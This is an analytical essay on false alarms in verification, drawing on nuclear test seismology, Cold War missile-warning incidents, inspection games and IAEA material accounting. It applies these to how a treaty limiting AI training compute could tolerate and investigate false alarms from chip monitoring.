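The tremor and the activity would have corroborated each other only if they had happened in the same place. The officials who raised the alarm combined the two signals before reliably locating one of them. A chip verifier could make the same mistake by linking a rise in flags at one data center to suspicious chip purchases intended for another.

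The standard criteria might not have settled the matter quickly. Carmichael puts the event's depth between 0 and 23 kilometers, a range that includes depths a drill can reach, and its magnitude at 3.3 on a local scale. If its body-wave magnitude were equally low, the current software would not try to screen it. Carmichael also calculated whether the pattern of surface waves around a source could identify a shallow earthquake. Even under ideal conditions, a success rate above 90 percent would require strong signals and more than 12 well-spaced sensors, which he considers impractical for most monitoring.

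### The 150-kiloton dispute

A calibration error troubled US–Soviet relations for years, much longer than the Kara Sea dispute, which lasted less than three months. The two countries had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* says the treaty was still stalled in the US Senate under President Reagan, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. His administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit several times.

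The charge depended on converting seismic magnitude *m* into explosive yield *Y* with a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* × log<sub>10</sub>(*Y*)

US analysts knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and could work out *a* and *b* from those. But hot rock deep under Nevada weakens P waves, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits them well. An explosion of the same yield would therefore register a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan.

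A small difference in magnitude makes a large difference in yield. If *b* is 0.75 and the Soviet site adds 0.3 to the magnitude, the Nevada formula would overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 10<sup>0.3/0.75</sup>, or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of nearly 380. US agencies corrected for part of this bias, but they disagreed for years about how large the correction should be.

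In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, using instruments close to the bomb. The results supported a larger correction, and with that correction the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

The equivalent for chips would be a training run of agreed size on the operator's own hardware, with the verifier present. Error rates measured in American data centers might be wrong for Chinese ones, which may use different chips, software and cooling. If the verifier applied them anyway, every Chinese site could look slightly suspicious for the same reason.

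### The vote on an inspection

Seismic data can show that an event was an explosion but generally not that it was nuclear. To find out, a state could request an on-site inspection under the CTBT, based on the network's data, its own intelligence or both. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council has to vote within 96 hours of the request, and at least 30 members have to approve the inspection. Inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers for aftershocks, radioactive gases and other traces of a test. The Council can penalize a state that makes a frivolous or abusive request.

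This vote is also a threshold, although it depends on governments' judgments and interests as well as on evidence. Abstentions have the same effect as votes against, so 22 unwilling members can block an inspection. The rule protects an honest state from harassment by a few rivals, but it would also protect a violator with enough allies on the Council. A dispute over how many inspections to allow each year had already helped to prevent a comprehensive ban in 1963.

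The Council has never voted on an inspection because the treaty is not in force. All 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first. Although 187 states have signed, the United States and China have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network operates provisionally, and the organization is still preparing for inspections. It chose Namibia to host a large field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

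The lack of inspections matters now because compliance is disputed. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes all the signatories as compliant. But Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports allegations that China is secretly conducting "decoupled" tests, in which the bomb explodes in a large underground cavity that muffles the seismic signal. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to imitate such a test. The stated aim was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Better detection might strengthen or weaken the allegation, but the CTBT does not yet offer a way to send inspectors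 to the site.

### Earthquakes do not adapt

A state can use decoupling to muffle a nuclear test, but it can't make earthquakes look more like explosions. An AI operator controls both the hidden training and most of the honest work surrounding it, so it could schedule permitted jobs that resemble training. An alarm threshold based on last year's false alarms from honest work would therefore be less reliable against such an operator than a seismic threshold based on last year's earthquakes would be against a nuclear tester.

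The seismic background is also unusually stable. Since 2009 the reviewed bulletin has contained between 34,000 and 39,000 events every year except 2011, the year of the Tōhoku earthquake. From 2012 to 2024, an average of 68 percent of events remained in the screened bulletin. Seismologists know what a violation looks like because governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty. A chip verifier would start with no confirmed violations to study, and the background activity would change with every generation of chips.

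Even in seismology, the rate of flags can change when the background does not. The share of events labeled "not screened out" rose from 3.9 percent in 2009 to 10 percent in 2010 and 14 percent in 2012. The number of events changed much less, so the likely cause is a change in the network or its processing. A chip verifier should expect its own upgrades to change its flag rate in the same way, and should test the old and new versions side by side.

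Radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test, may be the closest parallel to chips. Nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories also release it, so the background level depends on industrial activity. The CTBTO describes this background as highly variable. A project to understand it began in 2008 and was still running three mobile detectors in Japan in 2025.

Nuclear test monitoring and chip verification also differ greatly in access to evidence. Seismic waves cross borders, so 90 stations could measure North Korea's 2017 test even though the country had never signed the treaty. Every signatory can obtain the same data and check the analysis. Most evidence about chips stays inside the operator's buildings. If other governments could not examine it, they would have to rely on the verifier's summary to reach a verdict. A chip treaty could still bar its technical staff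 from issuing verdicts, but it would have to specify how much evidence each government may see.

The three-station rule may be the easiest part to copy. Seismic analysts review roughly 100 real events a day, along with the false ones that the software proposes. Suppose the illustrative fleet's verifier reviewed a chip only when three channels flagged it on the same day, and each channel had the telemetry classifier's false-positive rate. If the channels were independent, about six honest chips a day would need review, instead of 6,120 with the classifier alone. If 10 percent of each channel's false positives were common to all three (a beta factor of 10 percent), the number would be over 600.

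## False alarms in missile early warning

Like seismic analysts, missile warning crews look for agreement between different sensors, but they have minutes rather than days to find it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built networks of satellites and radars to detect a nuclear attack before the missiles landed. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and a submarine-launched missile can take much less. No such attack has occurred, so every warning of one has been false.

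### Three levels of conference

After several false alerts, US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated how the American system sorted its warnings. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a two-step check in which satellites look for the infrared glow of a rocket motor and ground radars then look for the missile itself. Fires, sunlight and other harmless sources can resemble a motor, so the satellites have to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the crews with false alarms. The senators called this balance a continuing problem.

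When the data were ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts conferred. One post belonged to NORAD, the US–Canadian command that analyzed the warnings, and another to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's command center and its backup. If the officers could not rule out a threat, they brought in more senior people.

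| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior commanders | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 |

The officers held about seven display conferences a day, but a possible threat came up only every four days or so, and they held a threat assessment conference only every four or five months. They held some routine conferences only because engineers had moved or reconfigured a sensor and expected odd readings, much as a chip operator might give notice of an update.

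Routine conferences rose from about 4 a day in 1979 to 12 a day in the first half of 1980, and possible threats nearly doubled. Hart and Goldwater do not explain the increase. If a treaty defined an alarm by its frequency, such as "the worst event of the year", a similar increase would require new thresholds within months.

The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. In October 1979 a radar on the Oregon coast mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon woke William Odom, a White House military aide, who found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 a Soviet submarine crew fired four real missiles in a training exercise. The area where one might have landed included Alaska,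 Canada and the tip of Oregon, Odom reported the next day in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

The other two warnings came from NORAD's own computers, with no missile or rocket involved. NORAD told the senators that its equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, which would mean three to five times in these 18 months. Two of those cases reached the second level, compared with about two of the 147 possible threats, most of which were picked up by sensors. The staged filter worked well on routine errors but much less well on faults within the filter itself.

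(The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, counts a fifth threat assessment conference, on June 6, 1980. A memo written that day, the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says the alert stayed below that level, so four is probably right.)

### A simulated attack in November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow got into the live system. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, because the scenario's designers had meant it to look real. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of official memos, includes the account of the incident that Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter.

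Unlike NORAD's staff, SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, their officers noticed that this data contradicted NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the display. The threat assessment conference declared the warning false in under six minutes. By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

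The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a more dramatic version from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. Odom wakes Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, calls back to report 2,200, and then calls off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski planned to phone the president. Gates heard the story secondhand and may have merged two incidents. He attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits the November 1979 incident, but the hour and the count of 2,200, which contains only twos and zeros, would fit the alert of June 3, 1980, better.

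Nobody ever established exactly what went wrong. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Cankaya wants every mismatch under a compute treaty to end in a finding of either technical error or malice. But NORAD's investigators could not determine what kind of technical error had occurred, even with full access to their own machines and no reason to suspect sabotage.

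Following the advice to test chip monitors regularly with known training runs would create a similar risk. The tests would produce the same signals that the verifier is looking for, so a test that leaked into the live data would be very hard to recognize as false. After the incident, NORAD forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning, and it later built a separate test center.

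### A failed chip in June 1980

The next false alarm looked much less like a real attack. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

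The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the sequence:

| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
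| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Officers had reason to disbelieve the screens because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. According to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the right people recognized the error within two or three minutes. Ending the alert took ten times as long. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the call triggered a standard precaution, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

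NORAD's own screens stayed clear throughout because their data came by another route, and its staff had no display of what they were sending to everyone else. Engineers later added one and changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack.

Three days later, while NORAD was running the same equipment in the same way to find the fault, the system sent SAC another false warning of 2,000 missiles. This allowed NORAD to find the fault, but SAC's crews had started their engines again. A software patch installed after the first alert should have caught the error but did not. According to the National Security Archive, the suspect chip, which cost 46 cents, never failed again in later tests.

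### Sunlight on clouds in September 1983

Errors in the computers downstream of the sensors caused the two American false alarms, while the sensors themselves worked correctly. The Soviet false alarm came from the sensor itself.

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, reconstructs how the Soviet Oko ("eye") satellites watched for American missile launches. Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit between 600 and almost 40,000 kilometers above the Earth, circling twice a day. Its sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the bright surface of the Earth, so it had to view the missile fields nearly edge-on, where a rising missile would appear just beyond the Earth's rim. Each satellite was in position for about six hours a day. Four could keep a continuous watch, but the designers planned for nine, partly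 because direct sunlight or reflections from clouds could blind some of them.

The edge-on view made reflected sunlight more likely to trigger a false alarm. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on September 26, 1983, it was mid-afternoon over the missile fields of North Dakota. High clouds there reflected sunlight toward a satellite at a shallow angle, and the software falsely reported one missile launch and then four more.

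The officer on duty at the satellite command center near Moscow was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. He had no direct way to check the report, but he judged it false and later gave several reasons:

- He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and five made no sense.
- The system was new, and he did not fully trust it.
- The warning had passed the computer's many verification steps suspiciously fast.
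- Ground radar had found nothing, even after several minutes.

The first two reasons lower the warning's likelihood ratio, in the sense used earlier for rival governments. A real attack was unlikely to involve only five launches, but a faulty satellite was quite likely to report that many. The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars could not detect anything beyond the horizon. For much of a missile's flight, they would have shown nothing even if the attack was real. The Soviet Union had also built over-the-horizon radars, but Podvig says they never played a significant role. The absence of a signal counts as evidence only once the sensor should have produced one, and seismic analysts apply the same reasoning to a station that records nothing.

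Petrov's story is much less well documented than the American alerts. The technical details are the best supported. Podvig confirms that Oko entered full service only in 1982, that its satellites and software had serious problems, and that engineers blamed the 1983 alarm on the software's handling of reflected sunlight. Accounts of what Petrov saw and thought come mostly from interviews he gave years later, after his former commander revealed the incident in the 1990s. Petrov made no entry in the duty log at the time and was reprimanded for it. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors that the alarm was false or did not report it at all. In 2013 he said he had never been sure the alarm was false.

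The evidence does not establish the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He could not have launched anything himself, and at least three more levels of command would have assessed his report. The Russian government has since said that no leader could have ordered a strike based on a single system's warning. Podvig argues that Soviet planners gave early warning a limited role and never required the system to detect isolated launches. But the alarm came less than four weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders were so nervous at the time that they might well have acted on a report of an attack.

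### A research rocket in January 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like the start of an American attack, perhaps a single missile from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin later said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

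Russia's satellites could do little to confirm or rule out the threat. Podvig notes that the older ones covered only land-based missiles in the United States, and that it was 1996 before the military accepted newer ones that could detect launches from the Atlantic. The older satellites could still have helped indirectly. If a single submarine missile had opened a larger attack, launches from the American missile fields should have followed, and the satellites would have been well placed to detect them.

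### What a second sensor can rule out

| Incident | Source of the warning | Independent check | What the check could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Radar, real falling debris | Satellites | No launch, if they covered the area |
| November 1979 | Test data in NORAD's computers | Direct data from satellites and radars | No missiles |
| March 1980 | Real missiles in a Soviet exercise | Satellites and radars | Missiles in flight, but not their purpose |
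| June 1980 | Faulty chip in NORAD's equipment | Direct data from satellites and radars | No missiles |
| September 1983 | Satellite, sunlight on clouds | Ground radar | Nothing until a missile rose above the horizon |
| January 1995 | Radar, real research rocket | Satellites | No launches from US missile fields |

Engineers designed the two-sensor check for errors like the one in 1983, when an infrared satellite registered sunlight as a missile launch. Sunlight does not cause this error in radar. But in that case radar could not confirm or rule out a launch quickly, and the officer on duty decided without it.

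The check worked best in November 1979 and June 1980, when a second data route that bypassed the faulty equipment exposed the error. The satellites and radars had made no mistake, so they did not need to correct each other. If SAC and the Pentagon had received only NORAD's summary, both types of sensor would have appeared to confirm the attack. A chip verifier could similarly use independent power meters, network taps and recomputation, but lose the benefit of their independence by passing every result through one piece of software. The parties should be able to read at least some of the raw data directly.

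The missiles detected in March 1980 were real, but it was unclear where they were going. A second sensor would only have made matters worse by confirming that they were real. A chip verifier faces the same problem when permitted work resembles training.

### Estimating the risk

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate how likely a false alarm was to start a nuclear war. Such models treat serious false alarms as random events with some average rate, and calculate how often leaders would mistake one for an attack before anyone could show it was false.

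The Senate figures are enough for a simple version. Let λ be the number of serious alarms a year, *T* the time leaders have before they must decide, and τ the average time it takes to resolve an alarm. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, which is a common assumption for waiting times, the number of alarms a year that are still unresolved at the deadline is

λ × e<sup>−*T*/τ</sup>

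Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months give a rate λ of about 2.7 per year. The November 1979 alarm took under six minutes to resolve, so the table uses average resolution times of 5 and 10 minutes.

| Time to decide | Unresolved alarms if resolution averages 5 minutes | Unresolved alarms if resolution averages 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | One in 150 years | One in 7.5 years |
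| 20 minutes | One in 20 years | One in 2.8 years |
| 10 minutes | One in 2.8 years | One a year |
| 5 minutes | One a year | 1.6 a year |

These are not estimates of the chance of war, because leaders could still decide to wait. How likely they are to wait is the last factor in any such model, but it depends partly on the political situation and can't be estimated from records of past alarms. The model also assumes that alarms are independent of crises. In a crisis, both sides move their forces, which could produce more alarms when leaders are most ready to believe them.

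Still, the table shows that cutting the time to decide from 30 minutes to 10 leaves more than fifty times as many alarms unresolved if resolving one takes 5 minutes on average. Halving the number of false alarms would only halve the number left unresolved.

### Layers or luck

Officials who reviewed the same American alerts disagreed about how dangerous they had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had come nowhere near to starting a nuclear war, and that people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. Brown told Carter there was "no chance" of an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data. The GAO thought the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 its officials told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

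The case for layered review is strongest at the lowest layer, the duty officers. They dealt with 3,850 display conferences in 18 months and passed on only a handful. The officers who rejected the warnings in November 1979 and June 1980 had good reasons, which contemporary documents record. They could establish these within minutes because the system had been designed with direct data lines.

There was almost no evidence about how well the last layer of review worked, because nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. The four threat assessment conferences and the alarms of 1983 and 1995 make six serious false alarms, none of which led to a launch. That record is consistent with a perfect system, but at 95 percent confidence it is also consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 39 percent per alarm. (At that rate, six successes in a row would still happen about one time in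 20.) The record is also biased toward successes, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the American alerts could have gone worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Brown put the number of Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year. If each flight lasts half an hour and the tests are spread evenly over the year, an alert as long as the 33-minute one in June 1980 has about a 1 in 150 chance of overlapping with a test. Such an overlap would be rare, but it would defeat the most important safeguard, checking the alert against satellites and radars, because they would show real missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* supports the point about political crises,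 noting that low tension in November 1979 made officers more skeptical from the start.

The US record is good evidence that layered checks can catch errors when an independent source of data is available in time. The 1983 incident is much weaker evidence for layered checks, because the check that mattered was one man's doubt, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done.

None of these cases shows whether the system would have recognized a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews who were good at dismissing stray data could have coped if a real attack had followed. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a true one. Petrov's best reason for doubt, that five missiles were too few for a real attack, would have been a dangerous rule if the Americans had known about it. The danger is greater for chips, because the banned run needs only a small share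 of the illustrative fleet. If a verifier dismissed small signals as unlikely to be a serious violation, an operator who knew this could cheat by keeping its signals small.

False alarms also affect the other side. After the press reported the November 1979 alert, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Hardliners in Washington drafted a reply that called the Soviet message inaccurate and unacceptable, and Moscow answered that it was not satisfied. The quarrel over an alarm that had lasted minutes went on for weeks, at a time when relations were already poor. In a compute treaty, the monitored party would have even more reason to complain, because the false alarm would be an accusation against it.

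### Days instead of minutes

A treaty verifier has much more time to resolve an alarm than a missile warning officer. The banned run takes a month on 960 chips of the illustrative fleet, so the model above can use days instead of minutes. If the verifier had 30 days and needed five on average to resolve an alarm, only about 1 alarm in 400 would still be unresolved at the deadline. The verifier could rerun sampled work, compare control chips, send inspectors and ask the operator for an explanation. It could also wait to see whether the signal persisted, which Petrov could do only for a few minutes.

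Noticing the signal takes some of that time. A run on fewer chips would take longer to notice, but it would also take longer to finish.

The verifier would lose the advantage of having time to investigate if the operator used all its chips for the prohibited run. Such a violation would produce a very large signal, but so might a faulty update that reached every chip at once, and the verifier would have only hours to tell them apart. Limits on the links between groups of chips would help preserve time to investigate.

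Waiting also carries a risk that does not arise with a false missile warning. If the violation is real, the operator can use the delay to destroy records and, once the run is finished, to copy the trained model to places the verifier does not know about. The verifier could reduce this risk by securing logs and stored traffic as soon as a signal appears, before deciding what the signal means. SAC's crews did something similar when they started their engines within two minutes. This was a small, reversible step that kept them ready to take off while others checked the data. On June 3 they shut the engines down soon after SAC's screen first cleared, but they stayed in their aircraft while more false warnings arrived and the command posts looked for the source.

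## How many false alarms an agreement can tolerate

The bomber crews could start their engines on a false warning because this used only some fuel and didn't involve accusing anyone. A false alarm under a compute treaty could make the operator lose weeks of work or damage its reputation, so the number of false alarms an agreement can tolerate depends on what happens after each one.

### Punishing the innocent

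Cankaya's condition for deterrence, *p* × *C* > *G*, has no term for false alarms because the theory behind it rules them out. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) designed protocols for computers that calculate something together without trusting each other. The protocols have at least a fixed probability, the "deterrence factor", of exposing an attempt to cheat, and they may accuse a party only if it really cheated. To show why the rule against false accusations is demanding, Aumann and Lindell describe a party that should send a random bit but always sends 1. A single run can't prove that it cheated, because an honest party sends 1 half the time.

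*Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest side can show to a judge and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Evidence about chips seldom meets that standard. A mismatch or an odd power reading is more like the single bit, since compliant chips can produce either one.

A treaty therefore needs a version of the condition that allows for mistakes. Let *D* be the probability that the parties punish a violator within a given period, and *F* the probability that they punish a compliant operator in the same period. A violator expects to end up with *G* − *DC*, and a compliant operator with −*FC*. Complying is the better choice when

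(*D* − *F*) × *C* > *G*

Suppose an operator gains 10 from a violation and loses 20 if it is punished. If the parties punish 90 percent of violators and 1 percent of honest operators, cheating raises the expected penalty by 17.8, which is more than the gain. If they punish 90 percent of violators but also half of honest operators, cheating raises it by only 8, so the operator is still better off cheating. A system that punished only 55 percent of violators and 1 percent of honest operators would deter cheating better, because cheating would raise the expected penalty by 10.8.

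A heavier penalty also falls on honest operators, who can leave. If the agreement is worth *V* to an honest operator over the period, it will stay only if *FC* is less than *V*. The penalty therefore has to satisfy

*G* / (*D* − *F*) < *C* < *V* / *F*

and no penalty can do so unless

*F* < *D* × *V* / (*V* + *G*)

Suppose the parties catch 90 percent of violators within a month, and a month of cheating is worth six months of the agreement's benefits. The limit on false punishment is then 0.9 × 1/7, or 12.9 percent a month. If cheating is worth 100 months of benefits, the limit is 0.9 percent.

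The facility power meter's day-long test has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, which gives each site about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm each month. If every alarm led straight to punishment, that risk would be acceptable for an operator with one site under the higher limit but not the lower one. An operator with ten sites and independent alarms would face a monthly risk of 26 percent, which is above both limits.

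Investigating alarms before punishing anyone can keep false alarms from leading to false punishments. Suppose alarms occur in 90 percent of months with a violation and in 50 percent of honest months. If investigators clear 95 percent of the innocent cases and mistakenly clear 10 percent of the guilty ones, the chance of punishment is 81 percent in a month with a violation (*D*) and only 2.5 percent in an honest month (*F*). Deterrence depends on the difference between *D* and *F*, which is 78.5 percentage points with investigation and 40 without it.

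The parties could also reduce the gain from cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes hardware that encrypts a finished model with keys from both sides, so the operator can't use it until the verifier has completed its checks and released its key. A hidden run on such hardware would be worth much less. But a false alarm would delay an honest operator's use of a model that may have been very expensive to train.

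### Inspection games

The formula treats the detection probability, *D*, as fixed, but it depends on how the operator chooses to cheat. Cankaya points out that the operator could build a replica of the monitoring system, rehearse in secret and use only the methods that worked. *D* therefore has to be the chance of detecting the operator's best method of cheating.

Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest that grew out of arms control problems in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspected party can manipulate. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) analyzes a case from nuclear inspection in which the operator decides whether to divert material, and the inspector sees an imprecise measurement and decides whether to raise an alarm.

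| | Operator complies | Operator diverts |
|---|---|---|
| **No alarm** | Inspector 0, operator 0 | Inspector −1, operator +1 |
| **Alarm** | Inspector −*e*, operator −*h* | Inspector −*a*, operator −*b* |

All the letters stand for positive numbers. The cost of a false alarm to the operator, *h*, is smaller than the cost of getting caught, *b*, because the model assumes that an investigation after the alarm finds out what happened. If *D* and *F* now stand for the probabilities of an alarm, the operator prefers to comply when

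*D*(1 + *b*) − *Fh* > 1

If investigations are quick and discreet, *h* is small and false alarms hardly weaken deterrence.

The game has no stable outcome in which the operator always complies. If the inspector were sure of compliance, it would never raise an alarm, to save itself trouble, and the operator could then divert safely. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behavior alone, the operator diverts some of the time. The inspector sets its threshold so that diverting and complying are equally attractive to the operator.

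The operator's payoffs determine the false-alarm rate, and the inspector's own dislike of alarms hardly affects it. In a numerical example by Avenhaus and Zamir, the operator's loss from an alarm is 1.2 times its gain from an undetected diversion. When they raised the inspector's loss from an alarm from 10 to 90 percent of its loss from a missed diversion, the false-alarm probability rose only from 15 to 16 percent. The probability of diversion rose from 6 to 84 percent, because the operator takes advantage of the inspector's known dislike of alarms.

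The outcome improves if the inspector can announce its threshold in advance and commit to it. In equilibrium, the operator then always complies, and a slightly stricter threshold makes complying better for the operator than violating. This is an argument for writing alarm thresholds into a treaty, though the parties could still keep how the detectors work secret to make evasion harder.

When a commitment to investigate alarms deters all cheating, every alarm is false. The verifier must keep investigating alarms it expects to be false, because the operator would have a reason to cheat if the verifier stopped. A long run of false alarms therefore does not prove that the system has failed.

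*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that when monitoring has no end date, two averages are enough to judge a test: the time to an alarm when the inspected party complies and the time to an alarm when it violates the agreement. CUSUM users already work with these averages. Negotiators might find it easier to discuss "one false alarm in 52 years and a 17-day delay" than a pair of error probabilities.

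### Repeated dealings under noise

No court can impose the penalty *C* on a major power, so the usual sanction is for the other parties to stop cooperating, at least for a while, which also harms them.

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel whose members agree to limit production but can't see one another's output. They see only the market price, which drops if somebody cheats or if demand is weak. When the price falls below an agreed trigger, the members start a price war, in which they all produce freely for a fixed period before returning to the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a false alarm, and the members know it. They have to start one anyway, because members would cheat if low prices went unpunished.

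A treaty could work the same way, with a suspension of the limits in place of a price war. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 a month to each party, a month of cheating brings in an extra 6, and 90 percent of violations raise an alarm within the month. Each party values a benefit 1 percent less for every month it has to wait, so δ is 0.99. A suspension of *T* months deters cheating if

δ × (*D* − *F*) × (1 − δ<sup>*T*</sup>) × *W* ≥ *G*

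where *W* is the total value of an agreement that false alarms interrupt from time to time:

*W* = 1 / [1 − δ + δ*F*(1 − δ<sup>*T*</sup>)]

| Chance of a false alarm per month | Shortest suspension that deters | Share of time the agreement is in force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 months | 99% |
| 1% | 8 months | 93% |
| 5% | 12 months | 63% |
| 10% | 36 months | 22% |
| 20% | None is long enough | – |

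More frequent false alarms interrupt the agreement more often. They also make it less valuable, which weakens the threat of losing it, so each suspension has to last longer to deter cheating. If the false-alarm rate is above about 12 percent a month, even ending the agreement permanently would not deter cheating. This limit is slightly below the 12.9 percent calculated earlier because the parties discount the future. Below the limit, a single alarm should lead to the shortest suspension that deters cheating, since a longer one would interrupt cooperation unnecessarily.

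The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied similar reasoning to arms control around 1990. A state can only estimate its rival's arsenal, so if both sides respond to every apparent increase by building more weapons, errors in the estimates can start an arms race that neither wants. They favored limited responses that begin only when the estimate passes a threshold. In a 1995 paper on trade agreements, they added a political reason for moderation. Governments sometimes face domestic pressure they can't resist, and an agreement with mild penalties may survive an occasional breach that would end a stricter one.

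A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If one of two such players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident breaks the pattern. In 1995, Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod tested two remedies in computer tournaments that included such accidents. A generous player lets some of the other side's defections go unpunished, and a contrite player accepts retaliation for its own accident without striking back. Generosity did well against players that had not adapted to accidental defections, but contrition did even better against players that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without making the player easy to exploit.

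The parties can overlook only some alarms, because overlooking them weakens deterrence just as excusing mismatches does. In the example where cheating added 17.8 to the expected penalty and brought a gain of 10, the parties could overlook up to 43 percent of alarms, chosen at random, and still deter cheating.

Contrition is harder to apply to a treaty. Wu and Axelrod's players knew when they had defected by accident, whereas an honest operator facing a false alarm knows that it did nothing wrong. The treaty could still require the operator to act as a contrite player would, by accepting the agreed response without retaliating, but this would be politically acceptable only if the response were small. Harack and colleagues mention a very hypothetical kind of chip license that would let each side lower the other's computing capacity in small steps and raise it again.

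### The goals of nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the best published precedent for stating error rates in advance. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

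Plants that handle material in bulk, as powder or liquid, can't count it piece by piece. They keep accounts and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 300, ships 280 and finds 512 at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kilograms. That material might have been diverted to a bomb or be stuck in a pipe, or the gap might be measurement error, which affects all four quantities. If the standard error of the MUF is 5 kilograms, a plant with no missing material will show a gap of at least 8 kilograms about one time in 18.

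In the 1970s, an advisory group set the agency's guidelines at a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent and a false-alarm probability of 5 percent (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). These rates determine the smallest diversion that an inspector can reliably detect. A false-alarm probability of 5 percent requires a threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero. For the measured value to exceed that threshold 95 percent of the time, the diversion must be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or 3.29 in total.

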